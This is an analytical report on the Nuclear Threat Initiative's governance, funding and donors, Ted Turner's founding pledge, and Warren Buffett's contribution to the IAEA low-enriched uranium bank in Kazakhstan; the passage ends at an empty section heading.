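# Who funds and governs the Nuclear Threat Initiative

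## NTI's board, budget and donors today

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) is a nonprofit organisation in Washington that works to reduce the risk of nuclear and biological catastrophe. Ted Turner, the founder of CNN, and Sam Nunn, a former US senator from Georgia, set it up in 2001. Its staff publish policy research, bring former officials from rival states together for private talks, and start projects that they hope governments will take up. In November 2026, NTI sent a delegation to Beijing to discuss nuclear "fail-safe" reviews, in which a state examines its own weapon systems for ways they could be used by accident, by mistake or without authority. The biosecurity programme, NTI | bio (formally Global Biological Policy and Programs), works on the treaty that bans biological weapons, on safety standards for research funders, and on AIxBio, the overlap between artificial intelligence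 and the life sciences.

### Who governs it

A board of directors chooses NTI's chief executive and helps to set its direction. According to *Meeting the Moment* (2026), NTI's report on 2025, the board had 23 directors on 31 July 2026, plus one honorary director and 18 emeritus members. Many are former senior officials, such as Admiral Mike Mullen, once chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, and Margaret Hamburg, who ran the Food and Drug Administration. Others come from Britain, Israel, Italy, Argentina and the United Arab Emirates. After a board meeting in 2018, Cathy Gwin, NTI's senior director of communications, said that the directors offer "critical input and insight" and help to guide the work. Mullen led the search for a new chief executive in 2025, and the board elected the successor.

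NTI has had three chief executives. Nunn held the post from 2001. Moniz, who had just finished as US energy secretary, took over on 1 June 2017 and joined Nunn and Turner as a co-chair of the board, according to NTI's *Ernest J. Moniz Named New CEO of Nuclear Threat Initiative* (2017). Christine Wormuth, Secretary of the Army from 2021 to 2025, became president and chief executive on 17 November 2025. Joan Rohlfing, a founding member of staff, was president from 2010 until June 2025, when she left to start a company with her son that will apply AI to nuclear risk.

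The board has elected Ray Rothrock, a venture capitalist, as its chair. The election probably came after 31 July, since the board list of that date still has Rothrock as an ordinary director. NTI presents Rothrock as the successor to Nunn and does not mention a remaining co-chair. Turner died in 2026. NTI (2025) had announced that Moniz would stay on as co-chair when Wormuth's appointment became public. The 31 July list gives Nunn as "Founding Chair" and Moniz as "Co-Chair and CEO Emeritus", which could mean that Moniz is still co-chair or that he has retired from both posts, probably the latter.

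Des Browne, a former British defence minister, is vice chair. When he was elected, NTI said he would help shape its strategy, including long-term planning, and take a larger part in its work abroad.

Most directors are unpaid. ProPublica's *Nuclear Threat Initiative Inc* page, which reproduces data from NTI's tax returns, lists 2024 pay of $178,747 for Nunn, as strategic adviser and co-chair, and $61,179 for Browne. Browne received $372,245 in 2016, more than anyone else at NTI that year. Turner received nothing from 2016 to 2024.

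### The 2025 accounts

Individuals supplied 47% of NTI's income in 2025, foundations 31%, corporations 19% and governments 3%. NTI published these shares without a dollar total, so they don't show how much each group gave. NTI takes no money from the US government but accepts it from other governments. Its 2025 donors include the British foreign ministry and Global Affairs Canada.

The donor categories are also imprecise. One donor, the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, is a public charity that hosts donor-advised funds, from which a donor recommends grants but the charity is listed as the giver. One person's money can therefore appear under an institution's name. Only two ordinary businesses are among the named donors, the Emirates Nuclear Energy Corporation and the investment firm Angeleno Group, yet corporations gave almost a fifth of the income. Perhaps one of them gave a lot, a company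 gave anonymously, or NTI counts as corporations some donors that a reader would classify differently.

Spending is easier to follow, because NTI gives exact amounts:

| Where the money went in 2025 | Dollars | Share |
| --- | ---: | ---: |
| NTI \| bio | 4,848,646 | 20.9% |
| Communications and public education | 4,132,924 | 17.8% |
| Management and general | 4,088,960 | 17.6% |
| Global nuclear policy | 3,623,940 | 15.6% |
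| Nuclear materials security | 3,211,467 | 13.8% |
| Fundraising | 1,614,257 | 7.0% |
| FutureSafe (AI and emerging technology) | 851,168 | 3.7% |
| Government relations | 579,613 | 2.5% |
| Other programmes | 238,169 | 1.0% |
| **Total** | **23,189,144** | |

NTI | bio is the largest single programme, but the two nuclear programmes together cost more, at $6.84 million. Much of the communications budget is probably for nuclear work too, since the public campaigns of 2025 were mostly about nuclear weapons. NTI does more work on AI than the FutureSafe line suggests. NTI | bio ran a tabletop exercise at the 2025 Munich Security Conference about extremists who use AI to engineer a virus, and AIxBio is now one of its main subjects.

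### Fourteen years of tax returns

US nonprofits file an annual public return, Form 990. The figures below, in millions of dollars, come from ProPublica's extracts of NTI's filings. Revenue includes investment income as well as contributions, and net assets are what NTI owned at year-end minus what it owed.

| Year | Contributions | Revenue | Spending | Surplus or deficit | Net assets |
| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
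| 2011 | 4.6 | 4.8 | 14.8 | −10.0 | 26.6 |
| 2012 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 14.0 | −10.0 | 16.7 |
| 2013 | 17.4 | 17.4 | 14.2 | +3.2 | 19.8 |
| 2014 | 15.7 | 15.8 | 13.9 | +1.9 | 21.7 |
| 2015 | 14.3 | 14.3 | 12.2 | +2.1 | 23.8 |
| 2016 | 14.7 | 14.8 | 13.2 | +1.6 | 25.4 |
| 2017 | 39.0 | 39.2 | 14.9 | +24.3 | 49.7 |
| 2018 | 30.2 | 30.8 | 19.3 | +11.6 | 61.6 |
| 2019 | 40.9 | 41.8 | 24.6 | +17.2 | 78.7 |
| 2020 | 14.1 | 14.9 | 23.1 | −8.3 | 94.6 |
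| 2021 | 12.2 | 12.4 | 21.7 | −9.3 | 85.2 |
| 2022 | 13.8 | 14.1 | 19.5 | −5.4 | 79.2 |
| 2023 | 17.6 | 19.9 | 19.0 | +0.9 | 81.3 |
| 2024 | 15.6 | 19.6 | 26.1 | −6.4 | 76.4 |

NTI received $110 million in contributions from 2017 to 2019 and spent $59 million. Contributions then fell by about two thirds while spending stayed high, and NTI ran deficits in four of the next five years. The drop may not mean that NTI lost its donors in 2020.

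The reason is that US accounting rules require a charity to record an unconditional multi-year pledge as revenue in the year it is promised, discounted slightly because later money is worth less. A conditional pledge counts as revenue only once the charity has met the conditions. If a foundation unconditionally promises $12 million in 2019, payable in three yearly instalments of $4 million, the charity books about $12 million of revenue that year. The 2020 and 2021 payments add no revenue, but the work they fund counts as spending. The charity therefore reports deficits in those years even if everything is going to plan.

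NTI's figures fit this explanation well. The surpluses of 2017 to 2019 total $53.1 million, almost exactly the rise in net assets over those years, and the deficits of 2020 to 2022 used up $22.9 million. The years 2011 and 2012 look similar on a smaller scale. But a large cash gift in 2017, spent slowly, would produce the same figures. Investment income offers a rough test, since unpaid pledges earn nothing. In 2019 NTI earned about 1.2% on its average assets, when short-term US government debt paid around 2%. In 2024 it earned about 4.4%, when such debt paid around 5%. A larger share of the assets therefore seems to have earned little or nothing in 2019, which would be true of pledges but also of cash in a low-interest account. Pledge accounting is a likely explanation for much of the pattern, and the pledges receivable line on the balance sheet in each full return would show whether it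 is correct.

It does not explain 2020, when NTI ran a deficit of $8.3 million but its net assets rose by $15.9 million. About $24 million was therefore added to net assets without being counted as revenue. Gains on unsold investments can have this effect, as can corrections to earlier years' accounts. Ordinary investment gains are unlikely to explain the full amount, because it equaled about 31% of NTI's net assets at the start of the year, while the US stock market returned about 18%.

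This complicates estimates of how much NTI depends on a particular donor. Foundations typically report the cash they paid in a year, and dividing that amount by NTI's revenue for the same year can badly overstate or understate the donor's share. In the invented example above, the foundation's $4 million payment in 2021 would equal a third of the contributions NTI recorded that year, though none of the payment was included in that total. Comparing several years of payments with several years of spending is safer.

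### The institutional donors

In her letter in the 2025 report, Wormuth thanks four supporters by name: the Peter G. Peterson Foundation, Coefficient Giving (a grantmaker, formerly Open Philanthropy, that funds biosecurity work), the Carnegie Corporation of New York, and Ray Rothrock with his wife Meredith. Warren Buffett, who gave $50 million for a nuclear fuel bank, advised the board from 2002. NTI announced his death on 1 December 2026.

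Carnegie Corporation of New York has the best-documented record among the foundations that support NTI's nuclear work. Its *Nuclear Threat Initiative Inc* page lists 16 grants since 2004, with dates and purposes but no amounts. The early ones paid for public education, including a 2006 campaign with families of September 11 victims. From 2016 to 2021 Carnegie mostly gave general support, which NTI could spend on anything within its mission. In September 2023 it switched to a restricted grant for "core support of NTI's nuclear program", which NTI may spend only on that programme. On 11 September 2025 it made another grant for the same purpose, for 24 months, and labelled it a "final grant".

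According to that wording, Carnegie will end its core support for the nuclear programme around September 2027. It could still make a later grant for a specific project, as it once did for a podcast about the nuclear brink. But core support is hard to replace, because it pays for salaries and for work that no other donor has asked for.

The MacArthur Foundation, for years a leading private funder of nuclear policy work, had already left the field and is not on NTI's 2025 donor list. With both foundations gone, the nuclear programmes will depend more on individuals and any remaining institutions. NTI | bio gets most of its institutional money from other sources, so it is less exposed to their departure.

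Two other past funders, the Gates Foundation and the Bright Horizon Foundation, are also missing from the 2025 list. The list covers only gifts from that year, so an earlier grant that NTI was still spending would not appear. The Gates Foundation is now connected to NTI as a member of the Bio Funders Forum, which NTI | bio convened in 2025 so that large funders of life science could agree on how to screen research proposals for danger.

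### Directors who give, or have a stake

Eleven of the 23 directors on the July 2026 list also appear among the 2025 donors, either by name or through a connected foundation. US charities commonly expect their directors to give, and NTI names everyone who gives $500 or more, so many of these gifts may be small, though a few directors have closer ties.

Michael Peterson chairs and runs the Peter G. Peterson Foundation, which Wormuth's letter names as a supporter. Louis Salkind is president of Bright Horizon. Rothrock, a donor, now chairs the board. He trained as a nuclear engineer, and the biography on NTI's *COVID-19 + Cybersecurity* page calls him a "clean energy advocate" and credits him as executive producer of *Pandora's Promise*, a documentary in favour of nuclear power. Imperial College London lists him as founder of FiftySix Investments and a board member of the Nuclear Innovation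 Alliance, which promotes advanced reactors.

These interests overlap with NTI's own work. Its Nuclear Scaling Initiative, a partnership with the Clean Air Task Force and the EFI Foundation (an energy research group that Moniz founded), tries to speed up reactor building by coordinating bulk orders. In February 2026 the initiative launched an online tool that assesses 35 reactor designs for possible buyers. Rothrock supports nuclear power out of conviction, and NTI shares his view within limits. Whether he also has a financial interest depends on what his firm owns.

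Emily Leproust, another director and donor, is chief executive of Twist Bioscience, which makes synthetic DNA to order. NTI | bio wants governments to require such companies to screen their orders for dangerous sequences, and the joint statement from its 2025 dialogue with Chinese experts called for mandatory rules. Leproust knows better than almost anyone how screening works in practice, which is a good reason to have her on the board. Her company also has money at stake, because the rules would impose costs on every producer, but a company that already screens would gain if its cheaper rivals had to do the same.

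Hamad Alkaabi, who sits on NTI's board, represents the UAE at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects and assists civil nuclear programmes. The Emirates Nuclear Energy Corporation, the state-owned company behind the UAE's nuclear power plant, donated to NTI in 2025. Senator Todd Young, who became an honorary director in 2026, is not a donor. He chairs the congressional commission on emerging biotechnology, and NTI | bio held an event with him on Capitol Hill in late 2025. NTI set up a programme to influence Congress that same year.

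NTI also disclosed transactions with interested parties on its return for 2024, as it did for 2016, 2017 and 2018. ProPublica says these include loans, grants and business dealings with people such as officers, key employees and their relatives, or with companies they control. Charities must tick a box on the return for such transactions, even quite ordinary ones. The box doesn't identify the people or companies involved; those details belong on Schedule L, a separate part of the return.

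This overlap is not evidence of influence, because people who already agree with an organisation are the most likely to fund it and join its board, and their views can predate the money. Evidence of influence would include NTI softening a finding after a complaint, or a director voting on a matter in which they had a stake. NTI says that funders do not determine its findings. Even if that is true, donors could still decide which questions NTI has the money to study. Carnegie's switch in 2023 from general support to funding only the nuclear programme is a mild example.

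## Ted Turner's founding pledge, 2001

Ted Turner paid for nearly all of NTI's work in its first two years, so he was better placed than any later donor to set its agenda. But he gave less than a third of what he had promised, because he had pledged shares whose price collapsed.

### From the first call to the launch

In 2000 Turner watched a report on *60 Minutes II*, a CBS news programme, about the thousands of nuclear weapons still deployed after the Cold War. According to NTI's *The Legacy of Ted Turner*, he then telephoned Sam Nunn and Charles Curtis, a former deputy secretary of energy. As a senator in 1991, Nunn had worked with Richard Lugar, a Republican colleague, to create the programme through which the United States helps to secure and dismantle weapons in the former Soviet Union. Turner wanted to know "whether a private organization could make a difference", according to SourceWatch's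 *Nuclear Threat Initiative*, which preserves part of NTI's early website.

Nunn and Curtis began a feasibility study that July. In October they and Turner visited Harvard's Belfer Center, which studies international security, and seven of its experts then wrote memos on what a well-funded private institution could do. According to the Belfer Center's *Turner and Nunn Take on Nuclear Threat*, their proposals included a network of expert groups in key countries, a major prize for leadership, and faster "blend-down" of highly enriched uranium in the former Soviet Union, which means diluting it until it is useless for a bomb. Turner had asked about nuclear weapons, but NTI's mission when it opened also covered biological and chemical weapons, possibly because of the study.

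Turner and Nunn announced NTI at the National Press Club in Washington on 8 January 2001. A photograph in UPI's *Ted Turner funds Nuclear Threat Initiative* (2001) shows Lugar sitting with them. Turner promised $50 million a year for five years, or $250 million in all. That annual budget would have been more than twice what NTI spent in 2025, even without adjusting for inflation. According to Disarmament Diplomacy's *Nuclear Threat Initiative Launched* (2001), Nunn called the money "small potatoes" compared with the size of the problem, but thought NTI could find niches and act as a catalyst.

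### What Turner promised and what he paid

The pledge consisted of stock in AOL Time Warner, the media company formed that same month by the merger of AOL and Time Warner. By October 2002 the shares had lost nearly 80% of their value and NTI was "strapped for cash", according to AccessWDUN's *Billionaire Warren Buffett gives money, advice to Nuclear Threat Initiative*. InternetNews' *AOL Time Warner's Year-End Whammy* reports that the company posted a loss of nearly $100 billion for the year and that Turner announced he would resign as its vice chairman. Tully (2026) takes its title, *I lost more money than anybody in the history of capitalism!*, from Turner's own description of his losses.

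The effect on NTI depended on whether Turner had promised a fixed number of shares or a fixed number of dollars. If he had promised shares, a pledge worth $250 million at the start was worth about $50 million after an 80% fall. To deliver the original dollar amount, he would have had to hand over five times as many shares. Contemporary accounts support both readings. AccessWDUN describes a pledge of stock "worth $250 million at the time", which sounds like a number of shares, while the Belfer Center describes an annual budget in dollars.

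The best figure for what Turner paid comes from *The Long View* (Preston, 2008), a profile in the Chronicle of Philanthropy, which reports that he had given NTI about $74 million, or 30% of the pledge, by June 2008. This is more than the $50 million that the simple calculation gives, but a fixed number of shares could still explain it if NTI sold some of them before the price fell. For example, NTI would have received $74 million if it had sold 12% of the shares at the original price, for $30 million, and the other 88% after the fall, for $44 million. Any real sales would have been at many different prices, and Turner may have paid partly in cash.

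The collapse does not fully explain the shortfall, because Turner treated another pledge differently. In 1997 he had promised $1 billion for United Nations causes, and half of it was still unpaid when his fortune shrank. The board of his United Nations Foundation, which he chaired, kept the amount but extended the time left to pay it from five years to ten, according to AccessWDUN's *Ted Turner to spend $500 million in next 10 years on U.N* (2002). By June 2008 he had paid $692 million. His fortune in late 2002 was about $1.6 billion, so paying NTI the missing $176 million would have taken roughly a ninth of it, on top of the $500 million he still owed the UN Foundation. He could have paid, but it would have been expensive, and Preston describes the NTI pledge as "up to" $250 million, which allowed him to give less.

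Inside Philanthropy's *Ted Turner* says he gave NTI the full $250 million, which is almost certainly wrong. He would have had to give another $176 million after June 2008, but NTI received only $254 million from all donors between 2011 and 2024. Unless he gave a huge amount between 2008 and 2010, more than two thirds of that money would have had to come from him.

Turner may well have given something after 2008. Neither of NTI's 2026 tributes to him includes a lifetime total, and ProPublica's extracts start in 2011 and do not break down contributions by donor. NTI's tax returns from before July 2003 would be more useful because it was then a private foundation, and US law requires private foundations to disclose the names of their large donors and the amounts they gave. Public charities can leave the names out of the public copy.

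### What the money bought

AccessWDUN reports that NTI had spent about $37 million on projects by October 2002, but the early NTI web page says it had "obligated" more than $37 million in awards and grants. The figure therefore probably includes money promised but not yet paid. It comes to about $21 million a year, well under half of the planned $50 million.

NTI was both a funder and an operator in these years. It had no regular application rounds, and most of its awards went to projects that its own staff had helped to design. NTI's *2003 Annual Report* lists 23 nuclear awards that were new or under way that year, worth up to $20.1 million together. These are some of them:

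| Recipient | Purpose | Award |
| --- | --- | ---: |
| IAEA | Spent fuel and reactor decommissioning at Vinca | up to $5,000,000 |
| Center for Strategic and International Studies | A coalition of 21 security institutes to press governments for threat-reduction money | $3,208,508 |
| Two institutions in Kazakhstan | Collecting and diluting the country's HEU | up to $2,000,000 |
| Russian atomic energy ministry's facilities and institutes | Studying how to dilute Russian HEU twice as fast | up to $2,000,000 |
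| IAEA | Advice to states on guarding nuclear material | $1,150,000 |
| A loan fund in Sarov, a closed Russian nuclear city | Civilian jobs for former weapons workers | $1,000,000 |
| RAND Corporation | Ways to reduce the risk of an accidental launch | $167,000 |

Two more awards, worth up to $936,670, went to the Belfer Center for work that included an annual report on US–Russian nuclear security programmes. Its experts were well qualified for this work, but they had also advised Turner and Nunn on what NTI should do, and so had helped shape the agenda under which they received the money.

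Outside the nuclear field, NTI and the World Health Organization set up a fund to get response teams to disease outbreaks within 24 hours. The fund helped pay for the response to SARS in 2003.

NTI judged many of these projects by "leverage", meaning how much money or action they drew from others. The example it used most was its $1.15 million grant to the IAEA. The US energy secretary matched the grant, and NTI's *Annual Report 2004* says the grant helped bring in over $35 million from other countries. Governments were looking for ways to prevent nuclear terrorism after the attacks of 11 September 2001, so some of that money would surely have come anyway. The American match is better evidence that the grant had an effect, because it was immediate.

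### Vinca

The Vinca Institute, near Belgrade, had a poorly guarded research reactor and 48 kilograms of fresh highly enriched uranium fuel, enough for about two and a half bombs. The United States, Russia and Yugoslavia agreed that terrorists might steal the fuel. Russia was willing to take it, and the US government was paying for the removal.

Vinca also held 2.4 tons of highly radioactive spent fuel, which was a safety and environmental problem for the people living nearby. Yugoslavia refused to release the HEU unless someone paid to deal with the spent fuel and decommission the reactor. The US government could pay to remove the HEU but could not meet this condition, because it had no legal authority to spend money on managing spent fuel.

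The State Department knew that NTI was worried about reactors of this kind and asked it to help. NTI committed up to $5 million, through the IAEA, for the spent fuel and the decommissioning, which met Yugoslavia's condition for giving up the uranium. On 22 August 2002 the HEU left Belgrade by air for a secure site in Dmitrovgrad, Russia, a move that NTI's money did not fund.

NTI (2002) quotes Nunn's belief that the project would not have gone ahead without this money. Nunn had an interest in saying so, but Richard Armitage, the deputy secretary of state, also called NTI's efforts "critical". Another government might eventually have paid to deal with the spent fuel, but the HEU would have stayed where it was in the meantime, and $5 million was a small price for removing it.

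Vinca also showed Congress and the administration a gap in their powers, and Nunn used the case to argue for more flexible funding. The United States, Russia and the IAEA carried out similar removals in Bulgaria, Romania, Uzbekistan and the Czech Republic. In May 2004 the US energy secretary combined scattered programmes into the Global Threat Reduction Initiative, with $450 million over a decade. NTI now says that it "catalyzed" a government programme that has since invested more than $3 billion. NTI had campaigned for such a programme and paid for Harvard studies supporting the idea. But the head of the IAEA had also urged President Bush to act, and it is hard to say how much credit NTI deserves.

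### Turner's aim and NTI's agenda

At NTI's launch, Turner said that he personally favoured the "complete elimination of all weapons of mass destruction", according to LittleSis' *Ted Turner has/had a position (Founder) at Nuclear Threat Initiative*, which summarises the Washington Post's report. NTI did not adopt this goal. Its mission in 2003 was to reduce the risk that anyone would use such weapons and to prevent their spread. None of its 23 nuclear awards that year was for work on abolition, and about half of the money was for securing, collecting or diluting bomb material.

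The awards seem much closer to Nunn's agenda than to Turner's. At the launch, Turner said that the United States and Russia each still had nearly 3,000 nuclear weapons on high alert, while Nunn talked about theft and about Russian scientists who could not feed their families. Nunn cared about alert levels too, and told the press conference that NTI would try to "reduce the pressure on the nuclear trigger", but the RAND study of accidental launch received less than 1% of the nuclear award money. NTI had also hired people who knew how to secure weapons and materials, including Laura Holgate, who ran its Russian programme and had managed the Nunn–Lugar work at the Pentagon.

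Turner seems to have accepted this from the start. In 2021 he told Hall, then NTI's vice president for communications, that he and Nunn had not needed to agree on abolition to make step-by-step progress. He was recalling events from twenty years earlier, in an interview that NTI published about itself, but the early awards support his account.

Nunn publicly moved towards Turner's position on 4 January 2007, when the Wall Street Journal published *A World Free of Nuclear Weapons*. His co-authors were George Shultz and Henry Kissinger, both former Republican secretaries of state, and William Perry, a former Democratic defence secretary who had sat on NTI's board. They asked the United States to adopt abolition as a goal and pursue it through practical steps, such as giving leaders more warning time, cutting arsenals and securing bomb material. NTI was already working on several of these steps,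 so it could adopt Turner's goal without abandoning its existing work.

NTI did take up the goal of a world without nuclear weapons, at least in part. It set up the Nuclear Security Project with the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford, to follow the article. NTI's *Annual Report 2008* has a chapter on the project, and the co-chairs' letter in it opens with President Obama's promise in Prague to seek a world without nuclear weapons. The *2013–2014 Annual Report* has a chapter called "The Vision and Steps", after a separate one on securing nuclear materials. By 2026 NTI was describing a world without these weapons as part of the mission it was "built around" in 2001, although its early reports give a narrower mission.

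None of these sources credits Turner with the article. Preston comes closest, writing in 2008 that Nunn did not at first share Turner's aim but had come to see it as critical. She does not say that Turner persuaded him. The article grew out of a conference at Hoover on the 1986 Reykjavik summit, where Reagan and Gorbachev had discussed abolition. The timing also counts against the idea that Turner's money changed Nunn's mind. NTI did not adopt Turner's goal in 2001 and 2002, when it depended on him most, but did so after he had lost most of his fortune and other donors had stepped in. He may still have influenced Nunn as a colleague during their years running the board together. Preston also reports that the influence went both ways, citing Curtis, who said Turner had begun to appreciate the more modest steps.

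### Looking for other donors

Warren Buffett made his first gift to NTI, of $2.5 million, in October 2002. "Up until now, we have basically been using Ted's money," Nunn said at the time. J.B. Fuqua, an Atlanta businessman who had earlier paid for a centre to train Soviet managers, then gave $1 million, which NTI said would support its campaign for a global coalition against catastrophic terrorism. The two gifts equalled about 2% of the part of his pledge that Turner never paid, so their main value was probably as a signal to other donors, which is how Nunn described Buffett's gift.

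On 1 July 2003 NTI changed from a private operating foundation, which mainly runs its own programmes, to a public charity, which US law generally expects to draw support from a wider group of donors. The change suited an organisation that could no longer rely on Turner alone, although NTI did not give this as its reason. By 2008 the financier Peter G. Peterson had become another major supporter.

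Turner helped with the search. Curtis told Preston that he had grown "more and more interested in leverage", by which Curtis meant that Turner's money could inspire others to give. Turner remained an unpaid co-chair until he died on 6 May 2026. NTI launched a Visionary Fund that year for its 25th anniversary. Turner had told Preston that he changed his will every few years and that people would have to wait until he was gone to learn which charities were in it. NTI's statement on his death does not mention a bequest.

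## Warren Buffett's $50 million for a nuclear fuel bank

In September 2006 NTI promised the IAEA $50 million of Warren Buffett's money towards a reserve of reactor fuel for countries whose suppliers cut them off. This fuel bank now holds 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan. None of the $50 million paid for NTI's own work. Buffett and his family's foundations have also given at least $35 million directly to NTI, with much less publicity.

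### Enrichment for fuel and for bombs

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors use fuel with up to 5%, and a bomb usually needs about 90%. The same centrifuges can produce both, and enriching uranium for a reactor is already about three quarters of the work of enriching it for a bomb. A state with its own enrichment plant could therefore make a weapon relatively quickly, even if it built the plant only to make fuel.

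A state might want its own enrichment plant because few countries sell enriched uranium, and any of them could stop for political reasons. If an impartial body guaranteed the supply, the state would have less reason to build one. Rauf (2015), who coordinated the IAEA's work on fuel supply from 2003 to 2012, traces this idea to Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech of 1953. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, revived it in 2003, and about a dozen proposals followed over the next four years.

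### What NTI offered

Nunn announced the pledge in Vienna on 19 September 2006, during the IAEA's annual conference. Buffett later credited him with the idea of a bank that no single nation controlled. In NTI's *Nuclear Threat Initiative Commits $50 Million to Create IAEA Nuclear Fuel Bank* (2006), Buffett calls the creation of a reserve "inherently a governmental responsibility" and hopes his money will help governments act.

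Buffett's pledge was conditional on two things happening within two years, according to NTI's *International Fuel Bank*. The IAEA had to approve the reserve, and its member states had to contribute another $100 million or uranium of the same value. NTI left all other decisions, including the location and the rules of access, to the IAEA and its members.

The offer was easier to accept because neither a billionaire nor an American charity would decide who got fuel. But NTI also gave up control over whether the bank would follow its plan for a reserve for states with no enrichment plants of their own, and the final rules contain no such limit.

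### Meeting the conditions

Governments took two and a half years to promise the matching money. The amounts below are in millions of dollars, as NTI reported them at the time.

| Donor, in order of pledge | Amount | Running total |
| --- | ---: | ---: |
| Norway | 5 | 5 |
| United States | 50 | 55 |
| United Arab Emirates | 10 | 65 |
| European Union (€25 million) | 32 | 97 |
| Kuwait | 10 | 107 |

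The US Department of Energy announced its $50 million share in August 2008, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *U.S. donates $50 million to fuel bank* (2008). The two-year deadline passed that September with neither condition met. Kuwait's pledge in March 2009 raised the matching money above $100 million and the total to about $157 million, including Buffett's share. The final amounts differed slightly. Rauf puts the American contribution at $49.5 million, and the Japan Atomic Energy Agency (JAEA) lists €24.4 million from the EU, plus $400,000 and in-kind help from Kazakhstan.

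NTI still needed the IAEA's approval, which it hoped to have by September 2009. Horner reports in *IAEA Board Approves Fuel Bank Plan* that NTI extended its deadline three times, each by a year. The IAEA's board approved the bank on 3 December 2010 by 28 votes to none, with six abstentions and Pakistan absent.

A year earlier, eight countries had voted against a similar reserve in Russia: Argentina, Brazil, Cuba, Egypt, Malaysia, Pakistan, South Africa and Venezuela. Cuba, Egypt and Malaysia had since left the board, and Argentina, Brazil, South Africa and Venezuela abstained this time. American diplomats had lobbied hard and had learned from the Russian vote, which some countries thought had come too quickly. India, which had abstained on the Russian plan, voted for the bank because it hoped to become a supplier. It could not be a customer, since IAEA inspections cover only some of its nuclear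 plants.

Buffett made his pledge in 2006, but some accounts date it to 2010, when its conditions were met. News coverage of the 2010 vote may have caused the confusion. VOA's *IAEA Approves Formation of Nuclear Fuel Bank*, for example, mentions the pledge without saying that it was four years old.

The pledge probably helped raise the other money. The idea had been around for decades, but these governments contributed after NTI offered to match their money. The deadline probably put little pressure on donors, since NTI readily moved it. Some of them might have paid for a reserve without Buffett, since preventing the spread of enrichment was already American policy.

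### Nine more years to fill it

Kazakhstan was the only country to offer a site. Its negotiations with the IAEA took nearly three and a half years, which Rauf blames on inexperience on both sides and on the IAEA's demands. The two sides signed an agreement in August 2015, under which Kazakhstan leases the storage building to the IAEA for one euro a year. Because Kazakhstan is landlocked, the IAEA also needed Russia's permission to move uranium across Russian territory, and it later obtained China's permission as well.

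Some supplier states wanted a say over where their uranium went. The IAEA's staff insisted on uranium without such conditions, because a supplier with a veto could have blocked a sale for political reasons, which was the problem the bank was meant to solve.

President Nazarbayev and Yukiya Amano, then head of the IAEA, opened the storage building at the Ulba Metallurgical Plant in August 2017. Welna reported that day, in *Warren Buffett Backs Nuclear Fuel Bank In Kazakhstan*, that it held 90 tonnes of uranium, but it was empty. The IAEA says it signed the purchase contracts in 2018 and received 32 cylinders on 17 October 2019 and the last 28 on 10 December. The sellers were Orano, a French company, and Kazatomprom, Kazakhstan's state uranium company, which supplied uranium enriched in Russia.

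The delay may have let the IAEA buy more uranium. In January 2010 it expected $150 million to buy 60 to 80 tonnes. It ended up with 90, probably because uranium and enrichment became much cheaper after the Fukushima accident in 2011.

### Who may draw on it

Under the IAEA's rules, a state can buy uranium from the bank if:

- exceptional circumstances have interrupted the supply of LEU to one of its nuclear power plants;
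- it cannot get LEU on the market, from another government or in any other way;
- it has a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which opens all its nuclear material to IAEA inspection;
- the IAEA's latest safeguards report found that it had not diverted any declared material;
- the IAEA's board is not considering a safeguards problem in that state.

The head of the IAEA decides whether a request meets these criteria and keeps the board informed, so a hostile board member cannot block a request just by voting against it. A state that buys from the bank must pay the full cost of restocking it. The state may use the uranium only as power reactor fuel, and it needs the IAEA's consent to enrich it further, reprocess it or pass it on.

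No state is known to have drawn on the bank. The Ulba plant said nobody had asked to since the bank opened, according to The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel*, which probably dates from August 2024. By then, Russia's invasion of Ukraine had disrupted the nuclear fuel trade more than any other event in the bank's history. Ukraine replaced its Russian fuel with finished fuel assemblies from Westinghouse, an American company. The bank could not have supplied those because it stores uranium hexafluoride, which a factory must still turn into fuel for a particular type of reactor.

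The bank was still operating in 2026. An IAEA team inspected its safety in September 2025 and was pleased with how it worked, according to the Ulba Metallurgical Plant's *Mission complete* (2025). The 2015 agreement with Kazakhstan was valid for ten years, so the two sides have presumably extended it. In May 2026 Kazakhstan signalled that it was willing to store Iran's highly enriched uranium, according to Dawn's *Kazakhstan open to taking Iran’s uranium stockpile, IAEA chief tells FT* (2026). That would be a separate arrangement, since the bank takes only low-enriched uranium.

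### The right to enrich

Many developing countries suspected that the bank was a way to stop them enriching uranium. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, and some early proposals for fuel banks would have made customers give up enrichment. The IAEA addressed this objection in its plan of November 2010, under which a state can use the bank and keep the right to build or expand its own enrichment plants.

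This probably won the vote, but it weakened the bank as a barrier to proliferation. A state can now treat the bank as insurance while it builds an enrichment plant. An American official told Horner that the United States mainly wanted to stop the spread of enrichment, while some other supporters simply wanted an insurance policy.

Goldschmidt (2009), a former head of IAEA safeguards, complained that the proposed eligibility criteria did not mention nuclear safety or security. The criteria still omit both, but the IAEA has largely dealt with the problem by covering them in the supply agreement that customers must sign.

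### The market and Russia's reserve

The commercial market for reactor fuel already works well. Rauf wrote in 2015 that the world had more enrichment capacity than it needed and that the market supplied over 380 reactor reloads a year, compared with about three in the bank. The IAEA designed the bank to be small to avoid distorting the market. That size is reasonable for a state with one or two reactors, but a country with a large nuclear industry would exhaust the bank quickly.

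Russia pays for its own reserve, which holds 120 tonnes of uranium at Angarsk in Siberia. Nuclear Engineering International valued the uranium at about $250 million. According to Modern Power Systems, Russia announced that the full amount was in place on 1 December 2010, two days before the IAEA's board approved the NTI plan. The United States also has a reserve, and Britain guarantees that it will not interrupt commercial enrichment contracts.

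The IAEA bank has an advantage over Russia's reserve at Angarsk because the IAEA owns the uranium. Russia has agreed in advance to release fuel from Angarsk when the IAEA asks, but it could break that promise, so a state in a dispute with Russia would be unwise to depend on it. Uranium shipped from the IAEA bank in Kazakhstan may also have to cross Russia, although the route through China reduces this problem.

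Rauf supported the bank but criticised how the IAEA ran it. Buying and delivering the uranium would cost at least $130 million, making it the largest purchase in the agency's history. The agency's external auditor had warned of high risks in 2011. Rauf thought the staff had told the board too little about their plans and that the donors, including NTI, should have demanded more. NTI had deliberately left the details to the IAEA, but it could have asked how the agency was spending the money.

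### Has it changed any state's mind?

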